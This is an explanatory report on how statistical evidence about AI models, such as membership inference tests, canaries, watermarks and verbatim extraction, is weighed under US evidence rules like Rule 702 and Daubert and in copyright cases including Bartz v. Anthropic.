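# Statistical evidence about AI models in courts and before regulators

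## What is statistical evidence about an AI model, and how does a court decide whether to hear it?

Statistical evidence about an AI model is one or more numbers that a party offers in a legal dispute to show what the model contains or how it behaves. It usually comes from an experiment in which an expert gives the model many inputs, records the outputs, and uses the pattern in them to draw a conclusion about the model as a whole. Sometimes the developer's own records settle the point without an experiment, but often they are incomplete or the other side cannot get them. Looking inside the model is little help, because a large language model is a file of billions of numerical weights, and reading them would not reveal a copied novel or a rule against hiring women.

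Five kinds of claim come up repeatedly:

- A work was in the training data. A novelist sues a company for training its chatbot on her book, and her expert shows that the model predicts the book's sentences better than it predicts sentences from similar books it cannot have seen.
- The model has memorised the work, meaning that it retains the text in a form that allows someone to reproduce it. Given the first fifty words of a chapter, it outputs the next fifty.
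- The model does something at a given rate. A newspaper alleges that a chatbot repeats its articles in one conversation out of every thousand.
- The model treats groups unequally. A hiring program passes 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women.
- The model is as accurate as its seller advertises. A vendor calls its detector of AI-written essays "99% accurate", and a regulator wants to know which essays the vendor used.

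Proving one of these rarely proves another. A model can be trained on a book without being able to reproduce a line of it, and a model that reproduces an article when an expert uses carefully designed prompts may never do so for an ordinary user.

### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Suppose the novelist's expert has a number. The judge decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides how persuasive it is, which is called its weight. The burden of proof is how strong a party's evidence as a whole must be. In most US civil suits, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

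People mix these up partly because "more likely than not" is both the usual burden of proof in a civil case and the standard by which a federal judge decides most disputes over admissibility. The admissibility standard comes from the Supreme Court's 1987 reading of Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule itself doesn't contain the phrase, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, had that omission on its agenda in May 2026.

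The judge, though, decides whether the expert's method is reliable, while the jury decides whether the book was in the training data. A federal appeals court wrote in 1994 that the "evidentiary requirement of reliability is lower than the merits standard of correctness." So a judge may admit a test while doubting its result, and may admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to federal judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) observe that disputes over statistical evidence are often about its weight or whether it is enough to prove the case, and that well-designed studies are generally admitted.

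### Rule 702

For expert testimony in federal court the governing text is Rule 702, which took its present form on 1 December 2023. Under the wording in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the party offering the testimony shows the court that, more likely than not:

(a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;

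(b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;

(c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and

(d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

A test of an AI model can fail any of the four requirements for expert testimony. The expert may have tested a different version of the model from the one in dispute, so the results don't help the court. Twenty prompts may be too few to support a conclusion. The method may not have been shown to distinguish texts the model was trained on from texts it was not. Even if the method is sound, the expert may have chosen the wrong comparison texts. The judge need not check these requirements unless the other side objects.

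What makes a method "reliable"? The standard answer comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision of 1993. The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. The trial judge excluded their experts because other scientists did not generally accept the experts' way of establishing causation. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test, and it gave trial judges five things to consider, now known as the Daubert factors:

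1. whether anyone has tested the technique, or could;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards exist to control how experts use it;
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

No factor is decisive and the list is open. *Daubert* changed the judge's job more than the list suggests. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that judges now have to understand the science well enough to assess it, where under the old test they could more or less count how many scientists accepted it. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent that this turned judges into "amateur scientists". The Bendectin plaintiffs gained little from their victory. The appeals court took the case back, applied the new standard and excluded their experts again, writing that it had received "only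 the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability."

That second ruling also drew attention to whether experts had done their research independently or only in order to testify. The committee notes in the U.S. Code list this factor along with others, including whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. Alternative explanations matter a good deal for claims about AI models. If a chatbot completes a famous sentence from a novel, the company may have trained it on the novel or on some of the many web pages that quote the sentence.

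The factors are also hard to apply to AI because it can be unclear whether the algorithm, the training data, or the system as a whole is being tested. Dellefave (2026), a litigator at the law firm Holland & Knight, draws this problem from the manual's new chapter on AI. An error rate measured on one population may not hold for another. The chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), advises courts to examine each system on its own facts even as precedents accumulate. Much of this concerns AI outputs that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial recognition match, and a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence also covers such outputs. But tests of a model raise the same difficulty, since a method that worked on last year's model may do worse on this year's.

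The 2023 amendment changed little of the rule's substance but corrected a common misapplication of it. *Daubert* had called cross-examination the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky evidence and let the jury evaluate it. Many courts held that whether an expert had sufficient data and had applied the method properly were questions of weight, for the jury to decide. In its note on the amendment, the committee called those rulings incorrect. The judge must first find it more likely than not that the testimony meets each requirement, and any remaining objections then go to weight. The committee's example is the objection that an expert with a sufficient basis for an opinion has not read every study in existence.

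The amendment was also meant to keep experts from overstating their conclusions. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who was leading a review of forensic science for the President's council of science advisers, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse for a long note on forensic evidence. Capra said no. But in its note to the eventual amendment, the committee does discourage forensic experts from claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and it advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The main concern was fingerprint and bullet evidence, but the requirement that an opinion go no further than the method supports also applies to an expert who testifies that a model "certainly" contains a book.

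### Frye, and places without a gate

Some states still use the older test, which comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that excluded polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) counted five states that still used it or a variant, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania. Maryland stopped using *Frye* in August 2020, when its highest court adopted *Daubert* by four votes to three, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* (2020). California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, uses a version of the general acceptance test known as Kelly-Frye instead of *Daubert*, according to the law-firm network ALFA International. Alabama applies a Daubert-based standard to most scientific testimony, but *Frye*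 probably still governs some categories, such as juvenile and probate cases, according to NCJI's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023).

The choice of test matters most for new techniques. If researchers published a method for detecting training data last year and carefully measured its errors, it has a fair chance of being admitted under *Daubert* but a poor one under *Frye*, because the field has had no time to accept it. The choice seldom matters in copyright cases, because they belong in federal court, and a federal judge in San Francisco applies Rule 702 regardless of which test California's own courts use. A state-law claim about consumer deception or privacy can end up in either state or federal court.

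Much of the world does not screen expert evidence this way. In civil-law countries such as Germany, the judge who decides the case generally receives the expert's report and gives it whatever weight it seems to deserve, and there is no civil jury to protect from bad science. Regulators mostly work the same way. A US agency in a formal hearing may receive almost any evidence that is relevant and not repetitive. In these settings, a weak method makes the evidence less persuasive but rarely gets it excluded.

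### Error rates

Whether or not a court screens statistical evidence before hearing it, someone has to judge how much weight it deserves. A yes-or-no test has two error rates. Its false positive rate is how often it returns yes when the true answer is no, and its false negative rate is how often it returns no when the true answer is yes. For example, a test that identifies 60% of the books a model was trained on has a false negative rate of 40%.

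A single figure for "accuracy" combines the two error rates and can hide either. Kaye and Stern describe a home pregnancy test that its manufacturer advertised as 99.5% accurate, based on one error in 200 assessments. But 198 of the women were pregnant. The test was right about the two who were not, which leaves its false positive rate almost unknown. A test that wrongly told 78% of such women that they were pregnant would still get two out of two right about one time in twenty.

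Refusals to answer cause a similar problem. Kaye and Stern discuss a small study in which firearms examiners judged whether pairs of spent cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners were right about all 30 same-gun pairs and all 45 different-gun pairs on which they gave an answer, an accuracy of 100%. But they called another 157 different-gun pairs inconclusive, and if those count as errors, accuracy falls to 32%. Specialists disagree about whether an inconclusive answer is an error. A vendor whose essay detector abstains on hard cases faces the same argument.

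### p-values

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is typically that only chance is at work. Kaye and Stern's example is the 1968 trial of Benjamin Spock for conspiracy to violate the draft law. The jury came from a panel of 350 people, including 102 women. If the clerk had in effect drawn names at random from a population that was half female, the expected number of women would have been 175. The p-value is the probability that the number of women would differ from 175 by at least 73 in either direction, which is about four in a quadrillion. Even a panel with 155 women would have given a p-value of about 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold that researchers conventionally use for "statistical significance".

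The calculation is easy because the behavior of random draws is well understood. It gives the null distribution, which is the spread of results to expect if the claim is false. No formula gives the null distribution for the claim that a model was trained on a certain book. The expert has to find out how the test behaves on books the model never saw, and a mistake there makes every p-value based on it unreliable.

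Courts often misread a p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance. The calculation starts by assuming that chance is the explanation, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true. In 2014 a federal appeals court made this mistake when it wrote that a p-value of 0.068 meant "only a 6.8% chance that the correlation was due to chance". Kaye and Stern call this the transposition fallacy and find it in Supreme Court opinions too.

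### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A confidence interval puts a range around an estimate from a sample. When Richard Nixon sued for the value of his presidential papers, appraisers sampled 500 of the 20,000 boxes. In Kaye and Stern's simplified version, the sampled boxes averaged $2,000 each, which gives an estimated total of $40 million, with a 95% confidence interval from $36 million to $44 million. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true value.

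The precision of an average or a percentage depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a few thousand randomly chosen conversations can give a precise estimate for a chatbot with many millions of them. The confidence interval around that estimate accounts only for chance differences between one random sample and another. If the company deleted the most damaging conversations before anyone took the sample, the estimate will be wrong even though the interval is just as narrow.

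The firearms examiners made no false matches in 45 tries, but that doesn't show they never make one. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, the "rule of three". With 45 trials the limit is about 6.7%, close to the 6.5% in Kaye and Stern's more exact calculation. If an expert runs 1,000 independent prompts and the model never copies an article, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If those prompts are a fair sample of what users type, a service that handles a million prompts a day might be copying articles 3,000 times a day. A thousand rewordings of one request are not independent, so they count as far fewer than a thousand trials.

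### Why a 1% error rate does not mean 99% certainty

A hypothetical test for whether a document was in a model's training data catches 60% of the documents that were, with a false positive rate of 1%. Someone runs it on a million documents, 10,000 of which were in the training data.

| | In training data | Not in training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 9,900 | 15,900 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 980,100 | 984,100 |
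| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 15,900 documents, and only 6,000 of them, or 38%, were in the training data. This happens even when the test works as expected. It correctly flags 60% of the 10,000 documents that were in training, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 that were not, which adds 9,900 false positives. An expert who concludes from the 1% error rate that a flagged document is 99% likely to have been in the training data makes the same mistake as the appeals court did with its p-value.

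Such a test might well satisfy Rule 702, since its error rates are known. It is also informative, because a flag raises the probability that a document was in the training data from 1% to 38%. But a flag alone would not meet a plaintiff's burden of proof for any one document, because 38% is below 50%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse in other cases. The likelihood ratio is the share of true members that the test catches divided by its false positive rate. Here it is 60, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 60. Odds of 1 to 99 become 60 to 99, which is 38% again. If the company's emails showed that it had downloaded a library containing the novelist's book, and this made the odds even before any test, the same flag would raise them to 60 to 1, or about 98%. The starting odds matter as much as the test does, and the test does not provide them. Kaye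 and Stern treat them as a subjective judgment about the other evidence in the case, so two jurors who accept the same error rates can reasonably reach different verdicts.

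## Can a statistical test prove that a work was in the training data?

The test in that example had a known false positive rate, but tests of real commercial models don't, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could establish one. A test can't currently prove that an ordinary published book was in the training data if the model's maker keeps that data secret. It can raise suspicion, but nobody can show how often it would give a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the book. Proof is more feasible if the author hid a random string in the text before publishing it, or if the model reproduces a long passage word for word. US plaintiffs have mostly avoided the problem by obtaining the company's own records.

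### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a way to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. The test usually scores a text by its loss, the average of −ln p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a four-token sentence gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4, or about 1.2. The test treats a lower loss as a stronger sign that the text was in the training data.

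A low loss alone does not prove that a text was in the training data, because a nursery rhyme or a standard contract clause has a low loss in almost any model. Several scores correct for this. One compares the loss with how small an ordinary compression program can make the text. Another, called Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. The most effective subtracts the loss of a reference model, which is a similar model trained without the text. All of these scores require the token probabilities. An outsider can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but for a closed model the company's interface has to supply them.

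The expert then uses a comparison set to choose a threshold. Suppose the novelist's expert scores 1,000 novels that were certainly not in the training data and sets the threshold so that only ten of them fall below it. The test then has a measured false positive rate of 1%, and the expert reports a match if the novelist's book scores below the threshold. The scores of the 1,000 novels stand in for the null distribution, so the result is less reliable the less those novels resemble the disputed book.

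Researchers usually summarise a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random outside text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The share of training texts the test identifies at a low false positive rate, say 1%, is more useful for supporting an accusation against a company.

### The wrong error rate

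Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the 1% in this example is the wrong number. What a judge needs to know is how often the test would flag this particular book if the company had trained the same model without it. The comparison set gives something else:

- Needed: the probability, over many models trained without the book, that the book's score passes the threshold.
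- Measured: the probability, over many other books, that a book's score in this one model passes the threshold.

The false positive rate estimated from a comparison set of other unseen texts can differ greatly from the true rate. In a deliberately extreme example from the paper, half of all models trained without the disputed text happen to predict it well, and none of them predicts any other unseen text well. The estimated rate is then zero, while the true rate is 50%.

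Measuring the right quantity would require training the model many times without the book. An outsider has neither the training data nor the training procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive even with both. The developer has both, but if it is willing to open its training data for this purpose, the data could be searched for the book directly.

### Old texts and new texts

An expert who needs 1,000 novels that were certainly not in the training data would most obviously choose ones that came out after the company finished collecting it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that this choice is flawed, because classifiers can tell older texts from newer ones without using the model.

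Das and colleagues tested WikiMIA, a popular benchmark in which the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the outside texts are pages from after the start of 2023. The best published membership test identified 43.2% of the training texts at a 5% false positive rate. A program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and one that learned which words were typical of each group identified 94.7%. On a benchmark of book excerpts, where the outside texts came from books first published in 2023 or later, the word-based program reached an AUC of 0.914, against 0.88 for the best test that used the model. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight benchmarks they tried, though only narrowly on some.

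This doesn't show that the published tests detected only dates, but nobody can rule that out, so their success on these benchmarks is no evidence that they detect training. An expert who compares a 2015 novel with novels from 2025 has the same problem, and opposing counsel could demonstrate it to a jury with a program that tells the novels apart without using the defendant's model.

A shorter gap is of limited help. Scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from one conference's template. Zhang and colleagues add that a narrow window only works for texts published just before the company stopped collecting data, so it can't help someone whose novel came out years earlier. The official cutoff date may also be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is more recent.

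### Unpublished drafts

Another possible test compares the published work with drafts the author kept private. If the model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, perhaps it trained on the published version. One problem is that drafts are usually worse than the finished text. A more serious problem, raised by Zhang and colleagues, is that a model can learn details of the published version from other sources. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter", and a company trained a model on the web after removing every excerpt from the books. The model would still predict the text far better with "Harry Potter" in it, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use that name. The test would wrongly suggest that the company had trained on the books. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise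 a book, which some authors offered as evidence when they sued OpenAI, is weak proof that it trained on the book.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this thought experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They added a large batch of scientific papers to a model's training data, and the model also got better at predicting similar papers that they had held out. The improvement on the held-out papers was 0.042 per token, in the same units as the loss, and being in the training data added a further 0.023. So an expert who only observed that the model predicted a paper unusually well would mostly be measuring the model's exposure to other papers in the same field.

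Neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 requires a mathematically guaranteed limit on false positives. The lack of such a limit is therefore a stronger objection to calling a test proof than to letting a jury hear about it, if the test uses a well-matched comparison set. The test's value as evidence would depend on how accurate it is when the comparison is fair.

### Accuracy when the comparison is fair

Statistical tests for whether a model trained on a particular document are not very accurate. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on random halves of large collections of web text. About half the models had trained on any given text and half had not, so the researchers could measure the null distribution directly. Using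 128 reference models per test, they got an AUC of at most 0.699 when training followed normal practice, and 0.553 for the largest model. In a small model, training twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The test was weak even though this design fully answers the objection about the null distribution, and no plaintiff could afford to repeat it for a commercial model.

Those models are small by current standards, and larger models might be easier to test. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data and sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The study matched training texts to outside texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-counting program that ignored the model had an AUC of 0.50 on the matched sets, which is chance level,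 as expected for well-matched texts. The best methods averaged 0.68. The simple compression-based score was among them, and it rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.70 at 13 billion parameters and 0.72 at 32 billion, so size helped, but the gain was small between the two largest models. Deliberately mismatching the comparison texts changed AUCs by as much as 0.42, which is more than the best method's lead over chance.

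The experiment by Banaei and colleagues comes closest to meeting the objection. The Allen Institute had released an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, along with its exact training order. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 0.1% of the text changed. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how difficult they were for the model beforehand, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. The Institute's original model served as the twin, with the same training except for the inserted documents.

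Training once on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, which shows that the effect was real. But documents vary so much that the effect is hard to see in any one document. With the twin model as a reference, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Without a reference model, no score detected more than 1.6%.

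This test has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 60 for the hypothetical test in the earlier Bayes calculation. After a match, a juror who began at even odds would put the probability that the company used the novelist's book at 79%, which is enough for a civil verdict. But even if the company had used her book, she would have less than a 4% chance of getting a match. If only one document in 500 was in the training data, more than 99% of the matches would be wrong.

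Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also makes detection easier. The test caught 79% of papers that appeared eight times in the training data, although that figure rests on about 100 pairs. A bestseller with many copies online is therefore a better candidate for the test than an obscure novel. The fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot removed little of the evidence, leaving 89% of the average effect in place.

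A developer might defeat such a test by paraphrasing texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) consider this scenario in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on paraphrases, ran nine tests with the original wording, and found that the tests performed much worse. They conclude that these tests can't stand on their own as evidence. That seems right when a developer is trying to hide what it trained on, though a company that paraphrased millions of books for this purpose would probably leave records.

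### Many works at once

A publisher with a large catalogue is better placed than a single author to prove that its works were used, because dataset inference tests whether a collection was in the training data by combining weak evidence from many works. In the OLMo experiment, the average gap between an inserted document and its partner was 0.71 times the standard deviation of that gap. Averaging over n pairs divides the noise by √n, so the average gap is about 0.71√n standard errors above zero. It must be about 2.49 standard errors above zero for a test with a 5% false positive rate to detect training 80% of the time. That requires (2.49/0.71)², or 13 pairs after rounding up.

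The number depends on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before the last stage of pretraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The retrained model does almost as well as the twin, which weakens the claim that nobody can approximate the null distribution. Anyone with the training recipe and enough money could approximate it. But this retrained model used the developer's exact mix of data, which a plaintiff suing over a closed model has to guess.

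Dataset inference also needs comparison texts that were not in the training data and closely resemble the disputed ones. If the two sets differ too much, adding more data does not solve the problem. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that were in neither model's training data with posts from the question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A publisher would need books much like its own that the company certainly never had, and such books will be hard to find if the company downloaded millions of them.

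Copyright claims are about individual works, and even a sound result for a catalogue doesn't show which of its books were in the training data. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), apparently a retitled version of *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, describes a method for listing works while keeping the expected share of wrong entries below a chosen limit. Each disputed work gets a p-value from its rank among texts known to be outside the training data. If there are 999 such texts and four have scores at least as suspicious as the work's, the p-value is (4 + 1)/1,000, or 0.005. The method then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests at once. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the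 chosen limit, and lists the k works with the smallest p-values. A further adjustment, based on an estimate of how many of the disputed works were in the training data, lengthens the list.

On WikiMIA, with a limit of 5%, the lists were wrong 4.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. But the guarantee holds only if the known outside texts come from the same population as the disputed works that the company did not use. On WikiMIA they do, because both are recent Wikipedia pages. In a lawsuit, the known outside texts would be new and the disputed works old, and an old book that the company never used could get a small p-value because of its age. So the method does not answer the objection that a matched comparison set is missing, because it assumes that one exists.

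The lists can also be very short. In one setting, with a 20-billion-parameter model and a limit of 10%, the method found 1.65% of the training texts. Banaei and colleagues ran a similar procedure on their matched documents, half of which were in the training data. The plain score identified none of the training documents, while the refined score identified 54 out of 4,832 and wrongly flagged three others. Such errors also create a legal difficulty. Liu and colleagues mention a suit in which the film company Strike 3 accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 films. A list of that length with a 5% error rate would include about 120 films that the defendant never used, without showing which ones they were.

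### Canaries and watermarks

An author who plans ahead can do without a comparison set. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, and hides it in the code of a web page that contains a chapter, where crawlers will collect it but people won't notice it. The hidden string is called a canary. Later, an expert computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the company never used the page, the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the draw, so the canary is equally likely to land in any position. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, which gives p = 0.001. In general, the chance that the canary ranks in the top k of N strings is at most k/N.

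This answers the objection because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw rather than from the training, so the expert can work with the one model that exists. But the draw has to be random, and the publisher should be able to prove that it was, for instance by depositing the full list with a third party beforehand. The string must also not influence anything else on the web. If a publisher hides canaries in 100 pages and reports only the best result, there is about a 10% chance that a canary ranks first by luck, so the publisher must disclose all 100.

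The bigger weakness is that canaries may fail to catch a company that did use the page, since the company could strip out hidden text or the model might not retain a string that appeared only once in its training data. Canaries also can't help with books already in circulation. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous canaries and reports an AUC of 0.892 over 36,000 trials, with a likelihood ratio of 73 in one configuration. Those trials were simulations calibrated to earlier research, so the figures are predictions, not measurements, of how the canaries would perform on real models.

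Watermarks apply the same idea to the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software rewords the text before publication to use more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour green words too, and an expert with the key can count them. In an example that Zhang and colleagues borrow, a passage has 28 green tokens, when about 9 would be expected. A count that high would occur by chance about once in 14 trillion tries. They report that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. No single novelist supplies close to 5% of a large model's training text, and few would let software choose their words, so the method suits news agencies and websites better.

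### Long passages

Verbatim extraction needs no preparation by the author. If a model is given the opening of a news article and reproduces the next several sentences exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If an expert tries P different prompts, and there are U roughly equally plausible continuations, the probability of producing the disputed text by luck is about P/U. Nobody can count U, and real continuations are not equally likely. These problems hardly matter for a few sentences of distinctive prose, because U is so large, but they matter a good deal for a cliché, a list of numbers, or a prompt that already contains the answer.

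Extraction is the strongest evidence available for an ordinary published work, but the model may have learned the passage from a website that quoted the book. Failing to extract a passage also doesn't prove that the company didn't train on the book. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily a membership test detected it, so one method can suggest that a book was in the training data when the other doesn't. How often models reproduce their training texts is a separate subject with its own case law.

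### What plaintiffs have used instead

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have admitted or excluded a membership inference test. The nearest dispute is over an expert's test for memorisation in a case against the AI company Mosaic. The authors in that case were defending the test in August 2026, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026).

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot, and the evidence of use came from files and paperwork. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021, and at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June. The company took at least two million from another pirate library in 2022. Most of the Books3 filenames identified the book,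 and the other two collections came with catalogues of titles and authors, so the plaintiffs' expert could look the books up. The collections included five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

Possessing a work does not prove that it was used for training, however, so the court relied on evidence about Anthropic's "data mixes", the selections of text that it copied from its library to train particular models. Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing what was in the mixes and then withdrawn it, and the parties were still disputing it. Because Anthropic was asking for judgment without a trial, it bore the burden of proof, and Judge William Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". He found that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage from library to trained model. He also assumed, without testing the claim, that the models had memorised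 the books, as the authors contended.

Ertan and colleagues point out that the decision involved no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The court did not need one, because it held that training on the books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The authors' proposed class for pirated books covered those books whether or not Anthropic had trained on them, so download records were better evidence for the piracy claim than any test of the model could have been.

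Sometimes the training text itself is in evidence. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a dispute over a legal search tool, the judge personally compared 2,830 questions from the training material with the plaintiff's case summaries and found that 2,243 of the summaries had been copied, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. An expert for Ross had also made a concession about the copying.

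All this depends on access to the company's files, which plaintiffs get only if the case survives long enough. In August 2025 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a claim by a group of authors that the software firm Databricks had trained its DBRX model on pirated books. They had alleged this "on information and belief", and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025) quotes his ruling that such an allegation needs supporting facts. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reported that their claim over an earlier model, MPT, went ahead. Plaintiffs who get past that stage may still have to fight for the data. In *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the two sides told the court they were at an impasse over whether Google must produce certain datasets and confirm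 that it had used them. A membership test may be most useful at the start of a case like the one against Databricks, when plaintiffs need a factual basis for their suspicion but do not yet have to prove it.

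## How is memorisation measured, and what have copyright courts made of it?

A company's files can show that it trained a model on a book, but not how much of the book the model retained. Researchers have found very little memorisation for most of the books and models they have tested, though a few large models have memorised some famous novels almost completely. The same model can seem to have memorised a chapter or none of it, depending on how long a passage the expert asks for, how many attempts are made and what counts as success. Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training works, and US courts have yet to decide.

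### Overlap and probability

The simpler measure is verbatim overlap. An expert prompts the model, compares the output with the book and counts matching runs of words above a set length. Without a minimum length, the count would include common phrases like "at the end of the". Researchers often set the minimum at 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Exact matching can miss a copied page with a few words changed, so *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) joins matching runs that are only a few words apart, then discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. It divides the number of words that remain by the length of the book to get the share extracted.

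In probabilistic extraction, the expert splits a passage into an opening (the prefix) and a continuation (the suffix), gives the model the prefix, and calculates the probability that it would produce exactly that suffix. This is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given all the text before it, so the model doesn't have to output anything. The older method checks only whether the model produces the suffix when it always takes the most likely next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) argues that this method can understate extraction, because a chatbot usually picks among likely tokens at random, and a passage that doesn't appear on the first attempt may appear on the fifth.

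If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges this to show that a chance q of at least one success requires log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts.

Suppose a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 90%. The results for three lengths of suffix are:

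| Suffix length | Probability in one attempt | Chance within 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 7.2% | 99.9% | 41 |
| 50 tokens | 0.52% | 40% | 580 |
| 100 tokens | 0.0027% | 0.27% | about 113,000 |

The expert also has to choose a threshold. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a suffix as extracted if its probability in one attempt is at least 0.1%. The 50-token suffix meets that threshold, but the 100-token suffix doesn't. At a 1% threshold, only the 25-token suffix would count. The model predicts the text equally well in every row, so two honest experts could report opposite results because they chose different suffix lengths or thresholds.

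### Ruling out predictable text

A model can also complete a sentence that was not in its training data, if the sentence is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The 32-billion-parameter version exactly completed about 7.5% of 10-token passages from Wikipedia pages in its training data, and about 1.8% of similar passages from pages outside it. So roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

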